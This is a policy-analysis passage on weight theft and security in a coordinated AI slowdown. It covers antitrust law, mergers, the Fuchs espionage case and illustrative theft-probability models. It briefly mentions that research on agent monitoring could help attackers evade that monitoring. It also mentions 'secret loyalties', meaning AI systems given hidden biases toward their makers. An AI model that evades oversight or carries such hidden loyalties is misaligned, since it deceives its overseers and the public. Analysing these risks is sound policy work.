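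In *Buist v. Anthropic*, filed in a federal court in California on 18 September 2026, four consumers allege that Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google agreed to slow the improvement of competing products. They want triple damages and a court order (Stan, 2026, *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*). The complaint relies on executives' public statements and press reports, with no internal documents. It describes an agreement "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". It also cites Amodei's remark that some safety talks would need an antitrust waiver as evidence that the companies understood the legal risk.

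The plaintiffs still have to prove an agreement. American courts do not infer one merely because competitors behave alike, and none of the 2026 documents commits two developers to slow down. A working coalition would be much more exposed, because its inspection reports, pace limits and breach notices would be written evidence of an agreement. Better verification among members would therefore make a plaintiff's case easier to prove.

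The risk varies with what they exchange. The following is a rough guide, since no court has ruled on these cases:

| What members exchange | Likely antitrust risk | Safer arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| Technical signs of an attack | Low | Share them directly |
| Whether each member meets the security baseline | Low to moderate | An independent assessor applies published criteria |
| How capable a stolen, unreleased model was | High | The breach office reports only an estimate of the lost lead |
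| Release dates, training schedules and plans for computing power | High | Only a government or an independent monitor sees them |
| A joint limit on the pace of development | Highest | A law or an explicit exemption |

The companies disagree about how much permission they need for safety talks. Amodei asked the government to mediate the talks or at least enable them, and said some would require a narrow waiver. OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said he did not expect to need one and pointed to airlines, which are allowed to share sensitive information for safety. He also said OpenAI had been working with Anthropic and Google for several weeks. OpenAI asked Congress for regulation instead. It backed the FRONTIER Act and a Senate proposal, then in draft, that would reportedly let the commerce secretary send government auditors to test models. If members reported to such auditors, they would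 have less need to show sensitive plans to one another.

In July, Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff introduced the Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act, which would create antitrust exemptions to make safety coordination easier. It faces serious opposition. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, said everyone should be "deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for regulation and an antitrust exemption together. Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the AI company Cohere, called the leading laboratories' proposals "a cartel by another name". Their suspicion is reasonable, since a rule that only large developers can afford would protect those developers from competition whatever their motives.

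Warnings about attacks have firmer legal support. The Obama administration told companies that they could share information to defend themselves against cyber threats, and some experts think the proposed safety coordination would fit within that guidance. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 went further, with an explicit antitrust exemption for companies that exchange threat indicators, such as an intruder's methods, or help one another respond to attacks. But Congress let the law lapse briefly in 2025 and then revived it through short extensions, one of which ran to 30 September 2026. A coalition would need to confirm that the law was in force before relying on it. Even then, the exemption would not cover an agreement about how fast to train the next model.

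European law offers less certainty. Constantin points out that the European Commission stopped granting individual exemptions in 2004, and that since then its only informal safe harbour for standards agreed between competitors has covered sustainability. Developers operating in Europe would have to judge for themselves whether their arrangement was lawful, and could find out years later that a regulator disagreed.

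## What happens to security when developers merge or help each other?

In a merge-and-assist arrangement, one developer stops competing and joins or helps another. This reduces the number of competitors, but it can also give more people access to the best models and methods.

The best-known promise to help a competitor is in OpenAI's 2018 Charter. OpenAI promised to "stop competing with and start assisting" any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI) before it did. It defined AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. OpenAI would settle the details case by case, but a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

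### Does OpenAI's promise still stand?

OpenAI's website still carried the Charter, including this clause, on 24 June 2026, but the new principles the company had published two months earlier left the promise out. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) expects periods when OpenAI will have to collaborate with governments, international agencies and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before it proceeds further. That describes cooperation between separate projects, and OpenAI could go back to competing afterwards. Altman also promised to be transparent about changes to the company's principles, but did not explain what had happened to the clause.

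Euronews (2026) concluded that OpenAI would no longer step aside. On paper this goes too far, since the Charter was still online in June, but Altman's later remarks point the same way. The Information's *Altman Describes Three Endgames for AI* reported in October that he had told employees about three proposals for developing AI safely. 龙, in *Altman提出AI发展的三条“终局之路*, a Chinese account of the same story, gives the details:

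- An international agency, like the one that inspects nuclear facilities, would enforce safety standards. Altman favoured this.
- The main laboratories would merge or pool their output in a body like CERN, the European physics laboratory. Altman called this the "Demis" option, after Demis Hassabis of DeepMind, who had suggested it about ten years earlier.
- One company would use its lead to deprive all its competitors of computing power. Altman called this obviously bad and said he included it only for completeness.

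He reportedly added that the first two would take a lot of coordination and that OpenAI could not give way to its competitors for now. The press got the remark second-hand, but it is hard to reconcile with a promise to stop competing. On 30 November, Altman and Brockman instead proposed that all laboratories agree on limits to how far AI's capabilities may exceed people's, according to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026). Their proposal would have every developer hold back, whereas the Charter asked only OpenAI to give way.

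The OpenAI Charter's clause on assisting a competitor was never easy to apply. OpenAI would decide for itself whether a competitor shared its values and how close that competitor was to success. When several companies are nearly level, each can argue that the others should assist it. The Charter also sets no security conditions for the project being helped. A coalition that wanted a workable clause would have to choose someone independent to decide when it applies, and require the recipient to reach a given security level before anyone sent it a model.

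### Four kinds of help

"Assisting" could mean anything from sending a competitor a research paper to handing over the whole company. The risk of theft depends on which form of assistance the developers choose.

| Arrangement | Copies of the weights | People with access | Networks joined | Value of the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharing safety research | No change | Nobody new can reach the weights | None, if members exchange only documents | Little change, unless the research reveals training methods or unrepaired faults |
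| Lending staff | No change | Borrowed staff join the recipient's own | Possibly, through their accounts and devices | Some people now know two developers' secrets |
| Lending computing power | At least one more | The lender's operators, unless the recipient takes over the site | The recipient's systems and the lender's | The lender's data centre now holds the recipient's model |
| Giving a partner access to a model | No change | The partner's staff can use it | A narrow link | The partner's accounts become worth stealing |
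| Giving a partner the weights | One more for each partner | The partner's engineers and hosts | None necessarily | The partner holds a better model than its own |
| Merging | More during the move, possibly fewer later | Both companies' staff at first | Eventually all of them | One project holds the best model and both sets of secrets |

Sharing safety research is the form of help that adds the least security risk. Amodei counts on it in his November essay, which describes a "Race to the Top" in which companies adopt safety techniques that others have published. In its Charter, OpenAI also expected to publish less of its research over time but share more of its safety work. Some safety research is still sensitive. A paper on how a company monitors its agents may help an attacker avoid the monitoring, and a method that makes a model easier to control may also make it more capable. Members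 could publish most findings and show the rest only to the few people at each company who need them.

Borrowed staff bring knowledge with them and take knowledge back, and the developer that borrows them often has to trust the lender's vetting. In the earlier illustration, 100 employees each had a 1% chance of turning dishonest in a year, so the chance that at least one would was 63%. Adding twenty equally trustworthy visitors with the same access rights would raise that to 70%. If the lender had vetted the visitors poorly and each had a 3% chance, the total would be 80%. However, safety researchers on loan rarely need the right to copy weights. Withholding that right removes most of the added risk to the model, though the visitors could still leak what they learn.

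Competitors already rent computing power to one another. *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) reports that SpaceX leased out the site after running into delays and mismatched chips when it tried to connect it to its other data centres. By November, SpaceX was making more than half its money by renting computing power to Anthropic and Google, according to *SpaceX earns billions renting AI compute to Anthropic and Google* (Udinmwen, 2026). SpaceXAI has not stopped developing its own models, however. A developer that did stop could hand over an entire site, so that the recipient's own guards, administrators and encryption keys protected the weights there. It would also have to delete its old models or keep protecting them, because they would still be worth stealing.

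A partner that only wants to test or use a model does not need the weights. The testing deal that OpenAI and Anthropic nearly made would have provided access without them. Ehsan (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI*, reports that the deal reached the contract stage before the companies dropped it. If an owner hands over the weights, it gives up control of the model, which is then only as safe as the partner's systems.

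Merging changes security the most, and it could make it stronger or weaker. A merged company can close duplicate data centres and reduce the number of people who can reach the weights. But it takes over its partner's accounts, suppliers and old equipment, along with any intruder already inside. When the hotel company Marriott bought its competitor Starwood in 2016, hackers had been in Starwood's systems since 2014. Marriott did not find them until 2018. By then the attack had affected an estimated 339 million guest records, according to the British data protection regulator. AI developers that plan to merge should therefore look for intruders before they connect their networks.

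### What a merger does to the odds

Suppose one developer has a 5% chance of having its model stolen in a given year and another has a 20% chance. If the thefts are independent, the chance of at least one is 24%. A merged project would have a 5% risk if it met the better security standard everywhere, and a 20% risk if it sank to the worse one. Both are below 24%, so a merger appears to reduce the risk even in the worse case.

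This leaves out what the outsider gains from a theft. Suppose also that the more secure developer leads the field, with the other developer six months behind it and the outsider ten months behind it. While the developers are separate, most thefts give the outsider only the weaker model, which moves it forward four months. After a merger, or after the leader gives its partner a copy of its model, every theft gives the outsider the best model, which moves it forward ten months.

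| Arrangement (illustrative) | Chance of at least one theft | Outsider's average gain |
|---|---|---|
| Separate, each with its own model | 24% | 1.3 months |
| Separate, but the weaker developer receives a model three months behind the frontier | 24% | 1.8 months |
| Separate, each with a copy of the best model | 24% | 2.4 months |
| Merged at the worse standard | 20% | 2.0 months |
| Merged at the better standard | 5% | 0.5 months |

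Sharing the best model leaves the chance of a theft at 24% but nearly doubles the average loss. Merging at the worse developer's security standard makes a theft slightly less likely, but the coalition's average loss is still higher than if the developers stayed separate. A merger reduces the average loss only if the merged project's risk of theft is below about 12.6%, which requires much better security than the worse developer has, though it need not match the better one.

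The result is different for two equally advanced developers. If they stay separate, they already lose 2.4 months on average, because a theft from either yields the best model, so merging helps even at the worse of their two security standards. Leaders therefore gain more from merging with each other than from absorbing a less advanced developer, at least when the threat is theft of weights. This may not hold for algorithmic secrets, because a single theft from the merged project could expose what both companies know.

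The transition to a merged company is itself dangerous. If the leader and the laggard spend the first six months running both sets of systems with the best model on each, and reach the 5% standard only afterwards, their risk over the first year is 15%. The outsider's average gain is 1.5 months, more than if the two developers had stayed separate. The merger improves security only from the second year. A company could avoid much of this risk by keeping the best model out of the weaker partner's buildings until it had rebuilt their security.

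### One project or several?

Some people want developers to merge completely, into a single AGI project for the United States and its allies. *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), a rough note from the research organisation Forethought, sets out the security arguments for and against this and concludes that the answer is unclear.

The case for merging developers into a single project is that it would have fewer security systems that can fail, and perhaps fewer models to protect. It could also spend more on security than any one of several smaller projects. It would probably work closely with the US government, so it could use the government's strongest protection.

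But a single project would be the only place to steal from, which could provoke more serious attacks, and these might come earlier, before its defences were ready. Some risks grow with the number of projects, but others grow with the number of people and buildings, so a large enough single project could be more exposed than several small ones together. The government could also provide or require strong security for several companies without merging them.

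Forethought believed that a single project would probably be harder to steal from but would give thieves a stronger motive, and it could not tell which effect was larger. It expected centralisation to do more to keep advanced models from less capable thieves than from China, which has the skill to attack a well-defended target and would have more reason to try. In RAND's terms, one project might put everyone's models out of reach of criminals and most spies, while making a leading state more likely to mount a top-priority operation to steal them.

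Critics of the note give more weight to the risk that staff will talk carelessly or spy. They argue that every additional project with a given capability employs more people who could do so, and they are more confident that one project would be more secure. Defenders of several projects reply that a centralised one might employ just as many people in total. They also expect the US government to be able to bring between two and five projects to SL4 and perhaps SL5. If it can, the main security argument for merging is much weaker.

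Whether Forethought's conclusion is right depends on what limits security. Money and published designs can serve several projects at once. Experienced counter-intelligence staff, specially built sites and scarce secure hardware are harder to divide. If these are what limits security, spreading them over five companies could leave all five below the level they need. Forethought listed this possibility among the main ways its conclusion could be wrong.

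Even if the government got three equally advanced projects down to a 5% risk of theft each, the chance of at least one theft would be 14%. A single project built to the same standard would be riskier only if its greater value made attacks on it almost three times as likely to succeed. That is possible if the attacker is a determined state, but it is a strong claim about ordinary thieves. On security alone, the case for one project therefore seems somewhat stronger than the case against it, provided that the merger happens early and raises standards.

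Forethought's best guess was still that centralising would do more harm than good, mainly because it would concentrate power. There would be no rival company with the skill and motive to expose misconduct. A small group could more easily give an AI "secret loyalties", hidden biases towards its makers' interests, without anyone noticing. Defences against outside thieves would not prevent this, because the people misusing the model would already control it.

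Some remedies for concentrated power bring back the risk of theft. One design in the note would restrict the single project to basic training and safety tests, and have it share slightly weaker models with several companies that adapt and sell them. Giving those companies the weights would increase the number of copies again. Having them adapt the models on the project's own machines need not add copies, but the project would keep the power to shut them out. The note also suggests making a leading developer sell its competitors the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective computing power used for its best model. That would limit how much a thief could gain from the buyers, much as giving the weaker developer an older model did in the example above.

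The effect on a slowdown is just as uncertain. A single project would have no domestic competitors to wait for, and pooled computing power could lengthen its lead. But China might respond by centralising its own work, and slowing down might be politically harder for a project the government created to beat China. Antitrust law also discourages monopolies, so private companies could not simply arrange such a merger among themselves.

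In the slowdown branch of *AI 2027*, a fictional scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in 2025, the US president effectively shuts down the AGI projects of five trailing companies and sells most of their computing power to the leader. The leader's share of the world's AI computing rises from 20% to 50%. By the time of this forced merger, China has already stolen one of the leader's earlier models. The scenario is not evidence that any of this will happen, but its order of events illustrates a timing problem. A government is most likely to want a merger once a rival state is close behind, which may be after the theft that the merger could have helped to prevent.

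### Klaus Fuchs and the Manhattan Project

The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, is the obvious precedent for a single national project. It had government money, military guards and strict rules about who could know what. But at its peak it employed about 130,000 people at sites across the United States, so the government still had many places to defend.

Soviet intelligence infiltrated the Manhattan Project despite its security. Historians know of no comparable German success, even though Germany was the enemy and the Soviet Union was an ally. This fits Forethought's expectation that centralisation works better against less capable thieves than against the most capable. However, the Soviets also had an advantage unrelated to skill, because some of the project's scientists sympathised with them.

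Klaus Fuchs, the most damaging of these spies, reached the American bomb programme through its partnership with Britain. He was a German physicist and communist who had fled to Britain in 1933. He joined the British bomb programme in 1941 and began passing its secrets to the Soviet Union that year. In 1943 Britain and the United States agreed to combine their work, and Fuchs went to the United States with the British mission that December. In August 1944 he moved to Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bombs, and in 1945 he gave the Soviets a detailed description of the plutonium bomb. He confessed in Britain in 1950, about five months after the Soviet Union had tested a close copy.

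The Americans had not investigated Fuchs themselves. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, asked the British to confirm that they had cleared the members of their mission, and accepted their assurance. MI5, the British security service, had received reports that Fuchs was a communist, but it judged the risk acceptable and did not pass the reports on. Groves later wrote that he did not see how he could have prevented the mistake without insulting an ally. In a coalition of developers, asking to investigate another member's senior researchers would be similarly awkward.

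The partnership also made Fuchs a much more dangerous spy. In Britain, he could betray only the British programme, which was far from producing a bomb. At Los Alamos, he had access to the best design in the world. J. Robert Oppenheimer, the laboratory's director, let scientists discuss their work fairly freely across divisions because he thought this would speed it up. As a result, a well-placed physicist could learn about much more than his own task. A developer that brings in a partner's staff also has to choose between working faster and restricting access.

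It is less clear that American checks would have stopped Fuchs. He had spent his adult life in Germany and Britain, so an American investigator would have needed the British files to learn much about him. Even with the files, the Americans might have cleared him. Security officers objected to Oppenheimer's communist associations, but Groves considered him essential and ordered his clearance in 1943. Two other spies at Los Alamos, the young physicist Theodore Hall and the army machinist David Greenglass, were Americans the project had recruited itself.

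Of around two dozen British scientists who worked at Los Alamos, Fuchs is the only one known to have spied there, and his case alone doesn't show how often a partner's checks fail. The British mission also did valuable work, some of it by Fuchs, that the project would have lost by keeping the mission out. Historians commonly estimate that without espionage the Soviet Union would have built its bomb a year or two later. The Soviets still had to produce plutonium, much as a thief of algorithmic secrets still needs chips. A spy who copied a finished model's weights might do damage sooner.

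International versions of the single-project idea would make this problem harder. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026), a set of unfinished studies, considers an AGI project that several governments would develop together. Each government would presumably want to send its own scientists, and none would be eager to share its intelligence files on them with the others.

AI developers that lend each other staff could at least share the evidence behind a clearance as well as the verdict. Suppose a company borrows twenty people, each with a 1% chance of being a spy, and the lender's check catches 60% of spies. The chance that at least one spy gets through is about 8%. A second check that is equally good and independent reduces it to about 3%. But if the second investigator sees only the lender's favourable conclusion, the second check may catch almost nobody, and the risk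 stays close to 8%.

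## Is a joint slowdown easier or harder to secure than one company slowing alone?

A developer that slows down alone has a simpler security problem. It only has to protect its own buildings, staff and suppliers, it shares nothing with competitors, and it can tighten its rules without asking anyone. But a thief who wants a frontier model can steal a competitor's instead. A coalition is harder to run and gives thieves a few new ways to get in, but it can improve security at every member that has something worth stealing.

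### What an agreement changes

Thieves can steal competitors' models whether or not those competitors join a slowdown. If four developers agree to slow down, the agreement does not itself change their defences, and the weakest of them is as easy to rob as before. It would therefore be a mistake to count the risk of theft at all four when assessing a joint slowdown, but at only one when assessing one company slowing alone.

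The risk an agreement adds comes from what its members share because of it. They may exchange unpublished research, lend one another staff, admit the same evaluators or report breaches to a common office, and each gives a thief another route. A merger is the extreme case. A developer that slows down alone avoids these risks, except those from any evaluators it invites in.

Members of a coalition also depend more on one another's security. A developer that slows down alone has already accepted that competitors will overtake it, so a theft from one of them only puts one more company ahead of it. In a coalition, a theft from any one member can defeat the purpose of the slowdown for all of them.

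### How the risk builds up over time

The earlier examples gave each developer a single chance of being robbed in a year. A monthly rate makes it possible to follow the risk as security improves. Suppose, for illustration, that the rate of successful thefts is 1% a month at each of three developers and 4% at a fourth. If the thefts are independent, the rates add up to 7% a month, and the chance of at least one theft in t months is

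1 − e^(−0.07t)

This comes to 57% after twelve months. For one of the 1% developers by itself, the chance is 1 − e^(−0.12), or 11%.

Both figures are the same with or without an agreement. A 1% developer that slows down alone still has an 11% chance of having its own model stolen, and there is still a 57% chance that an outsider steals a model from at least one developer. Joining a coalition therefore doesn't raise a developer's risk from 11% to 57%, because those are the probabilities of two different events.

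Now suppose that the members use the slowdown to work on security, and that all four rates fall steadily, halving every three months. The expected number of thefts in the year drops from 0.84 to

0.07 × (3 / ln 2) × (1 − 1/16) ≈ 0.28

and the chance of at least one theft drops to about 25%. The table compares this with other possibilities, using the same rate of improvement wherever a developer improves.

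| What happens during the year (illustrative) | Chance of at least one theft |
|---|---|
| Nobody improves security, with or without an agreement | 57% |
| One 1% developer slows down alone and improves | 53% |
| The 4% developer slows down alone and improves | 41% |
| All four improve together | 25% |
| All four improve, but what they share adds a risk of 1% a month | 33% |
| They share the same things and nobody improves | 62% |

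A strong developer that acts alone cuts its own risk from 11% to 4% but hardly changes the total risk. The weak developer could achieve half of the coalition's benefit alone, if it had the money and were willing. To cancel the benefit of the joint work, sharing material would have to add about 4.6% a month to the risk, which is more than the weakest developer's own rate. But an agreement under which members share material and neglect security is worse than no agreement.

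This example is optimistic because all the rates fall to a sixteenth of their starting values within a year. Developers may soon run out of easy improvements and have to wait for new buildings and chips. If the rates halve in the first three months and then stop falling, the chance of a theft during the year is 37%. If the members spend six months negotiating before anything improves, the chance is 48%.

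A longer slowdown also gives thieves more time. Without better security, the chance of at least one theft reaches 81% after two years. If theft rates keep halving, that chance never goes above 26%.

Attackers may try harder in the meantime. Lohn (2026) told a US commission on relations with China that China has growing reasons to steal AI. The leading models have begun to give a tactical advantage, especially in hacking, and their developers hold a backlog of thousands of newly found software flaws. Because Anthropic restricted Mythos, China would have to steal the model to learn what it can do. The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models Is a National Security Priority* likewise treats theft of models that companies use only internally as the real danger to the United States. A slowdown that kept more models unreleased would strengthen this motive. If the stronger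 motive doubled all four rates, and the members still halved them every three months, the chance of a theft in the first year would be 43% instead of 25%.

### How long a stolen model stays useful

A stolen copy of a model loses value as other models improve, at a speed that depends on what the thief wants it for. For hacking, it becomes less useful as defenders get better models for finding and repairing flaws. Suppose the copy is useful until the frontier is six months of normal progress ahead of it. If a joint slowdown halves the speed of progress, the copy stays useful for twelve months instead of six. If only one developer slows down, its competitors keep the frontier moving and the copy ages at close to the normal speed. A joint slowdown therefore has the disadvantage of keeping stolen models useful for longer.

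Combining these lifetimes with the theft rates gives the chance that some outsider holds a stolen model that is still useful.

| Pace and security (illustrative) | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|
| Full speed, no improvement | 34% | 34% |
| Half speed, no improvement | 57% | 57% |
| Half speed, rates halve every three months | 25% | 2% |
| Full speed, rates halve every three months | 6% | 0.4% |

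A coalition that moves at half speed has to halve the combined theft rate just to offset the fact that whatever thieves take stays useful for longer. The last row is awkward for supporters of a slowdown because it means the security case depends on developers improving their security faster than they would while racing. If they could improve it equally fast either way, theft would be a reason not to slow down.

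A company that wants to overtake the coalition will compare the stolen model with what it could build itself. If it is ten months behind and develops its own models at the frontier's former full speed, it would reach the stolen model's level in ten months, whatever the coalition does. If it advances mainly by distilling the leaders' models, a slower frontier slows it too, and the stolen model may stay ahead of its own models for twenty months. For some uses, such as helping to make a biological weapon, a stolen model loses little of its value even after better models appear.

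Some slowdown rules would also make a stolen model more valuable. In *How to pace the US frontier*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) consider letting companies automate AI research only with models that finished training perhaps nine months earlier. A thief who stole the newest model could use it for research immediately. The thief would probably have fewer chips than the model's developer, but for nine months would have a better AI researcher than the developer was allowed to use. A coalition with this rule would need its strongest security in place by the day training ends.

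### What slowing down frees for security

Suppose strict security makes researchers 30% less productive. A developer that adopts it while its competitors continue at full speed falls 3.6 months behind in a year. If four developers have agreed to move at half speed, all of them can adopt it without falling behind one another or missing their target, because the agreed slowdown is larger than the one security causes. A developer that slows to half speed alone can also adopt strict security without slowing further, but after a year it will be six months behind its competitors and may have lost customers whose payments would have helped fund the security work.

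A slowdown can also free up computing power. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that AI companies disclose how they use their computing power, have an independent auditor verify the figures, and shift some of it away from making models more capable. In their example, a company cuts capabilities research from 64% of its computing power to 19%. Most of the freed power goes to serving customers, which rises from 19% to 51% of the total, while other research rises from 4% to 11%.

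That example has no separate category for protecting the weights. A developer could use some of the spare capacity to have AI agents search its own code for flaws, or to offset the losses from encryption and isolation. It could also serve more customers, which would bring in revenue but do nothing to prevent theft. Engineers who stop working on the next training run could help rebuild internal systems, but they can't replace people who know how to catch spies.

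The time gained may also be too short. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15% cap on capabilities research from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve their successors very quickly, by a year. The extra year would help a good deal with ordinary weaknesses, but it might end before the special buildings and chips were ready, which the SL5 Task Force is targeting for 2028 or 2029.

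A coalition could tie its speed limit to security, so that nobody had to trust members to spend the extra time on security. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, describes pacing as going faster when people are comfortable with security and resilience, and slower when acceleration would overwhelm institutions, though he adds that nobody has agreed how to put this into practice. One version would keep the speed limit until every member had passed a security test, which would give the stronger members a reason to help the weakest one. However, a member that wanted the slowdown to last longer could fail the test on purpose, so the rule would also need a date after which the others could proceed without it.

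### Can the United States afford to slow down?

Most of the public argument is about China. In *How China Thinks About AI*, Thompson (2026) describes an argument he often hears: America must slow down before it builds something beyond human control, but it can't unless China does, and China won't, so America can't. Supporters of a slowdown usually dispute the second step, that America can't slow down without China.

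In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, written for the research organisation Forethought, Parrack (2026) takes the safety argument for granted and asks only whether the United States would lose its advantage by pacing. He uses "pacing" to mean running research on frontier models below its maximum speed, for example by capping its computing power, while companies keep selling and using AI. He concludes that the country can do this without losing its advantage, which comes mainly from a lead of several years in computing power rather than the few months by which its models are ahead.

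He estimates that the United States has about nine times as much AI computing power as China, and that one leading American laboratory has about 3.5 times as much as a Chinese counterpart. More chips allow more experiments and more artificial researchers, but research is hard to run in parallel, so he estimates that the American laboratory would do research about 1.9 times as fast if both had equally capable models. These figures imply that research speed grows roughly with the square root of computing power.

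If that is right, the earlier example was too pessimistic. It assumed that the outsider kept up the coalition's former pace and so closed a ten-month lead in twenty months. By Parrack's figures, a Chinese laboratory would move at about 53% of the American laboratory's full speed, so an American laboratory at half speed would lose ground very slowly.

Recent results fit this estimate poorly. The best Chinese open-weight model was only about three months behind the frontier in December 2026, which is surprisingly close if its developer does research at half the speed. The American advantage in speed may be smaller than Parrack thinks, or too recent to have had much effect. Chinese developers may also be making up the difference by copying.

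Parrack gives three further reasons. First, rushing causes its own delays, as when failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release set OpenAI back by weeks to months. That is one company's experience in a bad year, and avoiding such delays would not make up for running at half speed for long. Second, the United States could deploy about nine times as many AI workers as China even if their models were equally good. Third, he calls the American lead "functionally illusory" if China can steal most of it overnight, and says that pacing would allow time to secure the laboratories.

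A thief who copies a model does not get the chips, so if chips are the real advantage, a theft does less lasting damage. But a slowdown reduces that advantage. Suppose a theft makes a Chinese laboratory's model equal to the best American one. At full speed, the American laboratory would be nearly six months ahead again after a year. At half speed, it would move slightly more slowly than the Chinese one and never recover its lead. A country therefore needs good security more when it is slowing down than when it is racing, even if it has far more chips.

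Parrack considers what happens if China pools its computing power and the United States can't, if controls on chip exports fail, or if the United States accidentally loses its lead. The first two can be roughly estimated. If the leading American laboratory holds a fifth of the country's computing power, it would have only 1.8 times as much as a single Chinese project using all of China's. A ten-month lead at half speed would then last about forty months. If China instead gained enough chips to cut the American advantage from nine times to three, with the chips spread among companies as before, the lead would last about two years. A slowdown might still be feasible in both cases, but there would be much less time to recover from a theft.

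The future of the export controls is uncertain. In December, Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* described a choice between enforcing them strictly and taking a "transactional approach with China". In two scenarios for 2028, Anthropic links a continued American lead to tighter controls and to stopping Chinese companies from distilling American models. Anthropic would benefit commercially from both policies because it sells such models and competes with the Chinese companies.

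Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* makes a related argument about much milder measures. It starts from a tenfold American advantage in computing power and estimates that proposed safety laws would add 1–2% to the cost of training, leaving an advantage of about 9.8 times. The argument is persuasive for those laws, but running research at half speed would sacrifice much more.

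#### Security before speed

In *The frontier labs are about to hand superintelligence to China*, Harjas (2026) argues that it makes no sense for America to let the laboratories push the frontier at all until they can withstand state-backed hackers. If China stole an AI system that could do research better than people, the United States would lose its advantage at the worst moment and have no lead left to use for safety work.

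The argument holds if theft is likely and quick, but Harjas's main evidence is Hacktron's break-in at OpenAI, which did not reach the weights. A stronger objection is that developers might never meet the condition, since RAND's experts disagreed widely about stopping a leading state. A rule that forbids progress until security is perfect could permanently halt progress in the countries that obey it.

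A coalition could choose a less absolute test, such as requiring each developer to have a 90% chance of avoiding theft of its model for two years. To pass, a developer would need a theft rate of at most 0.44% a month. In the illustrative group of four, if the rates halved every three months, the three stronger developers would pass after about four months and the weakest after almost ten. If four developers each only just passed, there would still be a 34% chance that at least one of them had its model stolen within the two years.

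#### Critics who expect China to gain

Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, calls slowing down an act of self-sabotage. He thinks Amodei's plan threatens both ways to win the race, which are publishing the open-weight model that everyone else builds on and reaching superintelligence first. He points out that China already leads in open-weight models and that people downloaded the Chinese model Qwen three billion times in six months. President Trump seems to share the worry about falling behind. Lee (2026), in *Dark models*, reports that Trump answered the industry's calls for a slowdown by announcing a new agency, AI Force.

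Leavy's point about open-weight models is a fair objection to rules that would make publishing weights difficult, since developers around the world might then depend on Chinese models. But while an open-weight strategy can win users and influence, it can't preserve a lead in capability, because China can download the model too.

His second point assumes that American progress does not spread to other countries. Lifland and colleagues argue that a slowdown by the United States alone would slow China as well, because Chinese companies would have less capable models to distill and worse algorithms and models to steal. An outsider that copies more therefore gains less when the leaders slow down. Suppose that 40% of an outsider's progress comes from copying the coalition and the rest from its own work. If the coalition drops to half speed, the outsider drops to 80% of its former speed, and a ten-month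 lead lasts 33 months instead of the 20 it would last if the outsider kept its full speed.

There is good reason to think that Chinese companies copy a lot. Townsend (2026) reports in *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities* that the NSA, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA say companies based in China distill American frontier models. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found, in a joint report by congressional chairmen, that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models. Neither source gives a percentage to replace the 40% in the example, and "much" could mean a share that makes a unilateral American slowdown fairly safe or one that does not.

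### American, allied or Chinese members

A coalition of American companies is the easiest to secure. Its members are under one government, which can vet their staff, warn them about attacks and punish those that break the rules. Lifland and colleagues think the US government could, with hardly any preparation, require its companies to pace frontier development. There are also few companies to secure. In *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, Gul (2026) counts three American frontier champions, compared with a changing group of dozens in China. But an American coalition leaves out the state most likely to steal from it, which would remain free to develop AI at full speed.

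Allied members would bring more chips and leave fewer places where a developer could move to escape the rules. Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026) argue in *The Compute Coalition* that AI infrastructure will shape the balance of power and that democracies have only a narrow window to pull ahead.

Allies' own companies and data centres would also need protecting. If two allied developers, each with a 2% chance of theft a month, joined the illustrative group of four, the chance of at least one theft a year among the members would rise from 57% to 73%. Most of that increase comes from counting two more developers, which thieves could already have robbed before they joined. The added risk comes from anything the American members then give them, such as a better model or access to staff.

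#### If China joins

An agreement that includes China deals with the main objection to slowing down. Wagman (2026) argues in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* that restraint is rational only if each side is confident enough that the other is restrained too, and proposes shared warning signs and enforceable brakes that don't depend on trust. AEI's *The US Can Slow Down AI and Stay Ahead of China* (2026) agrees that if the United States is considering a slowdown, it has to get serious about Chinese restraint. A ten-month American lead would run out after twenty months if only the United States moved at half speed, but it would stay the same size if both countries did.

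That stability could make theft more tempting. An outsider moving at full speed can catch up with a slow coalition without stealing anything, but a member held to the leader's pace stays second for as long as it keeps the agreement. *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) argues that China will not accept a deal that makes second place permanent, and that the United States must be ready to threaten "throttling" to get a mutual one. If China signed such a deal under pressure, stealing a model would be its quickest way out of second place. Letting China catch up in stages would weaken that motive, but the United States would give up the lead that critics of a slowdown most want to keep.

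Theft is also an unusually convenient way to cheat. Secretly training a large model takes many chips for months, which gives inspectors some chance of noticing, but a country that steals a model skips the training and can run the copy on chips it has declared for ordinary customers. An agreement that limits only training would not cover this, so inspectors would also need to check which models the chips are running. Punishing a theft would also be difficult if, as Lee argues, AI is making Chinese cyberattacks harder to detect and punish.

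Joint research would need particular care. Tromblay (2025), in *From Outside Assaults to Insider Threats*, considers insiders the most damaging route for Chinese economic espionage and lists technology transfer disguised as collaboration as another. The two countries could limit their exchanges to safety findings they were willing to publish. They would also have to agree on how to handle open-weight models. If Chinese members kept publishing models close to the frontier, outsiders could remain only a few months behind even if the agreement protected American weights perfectly.

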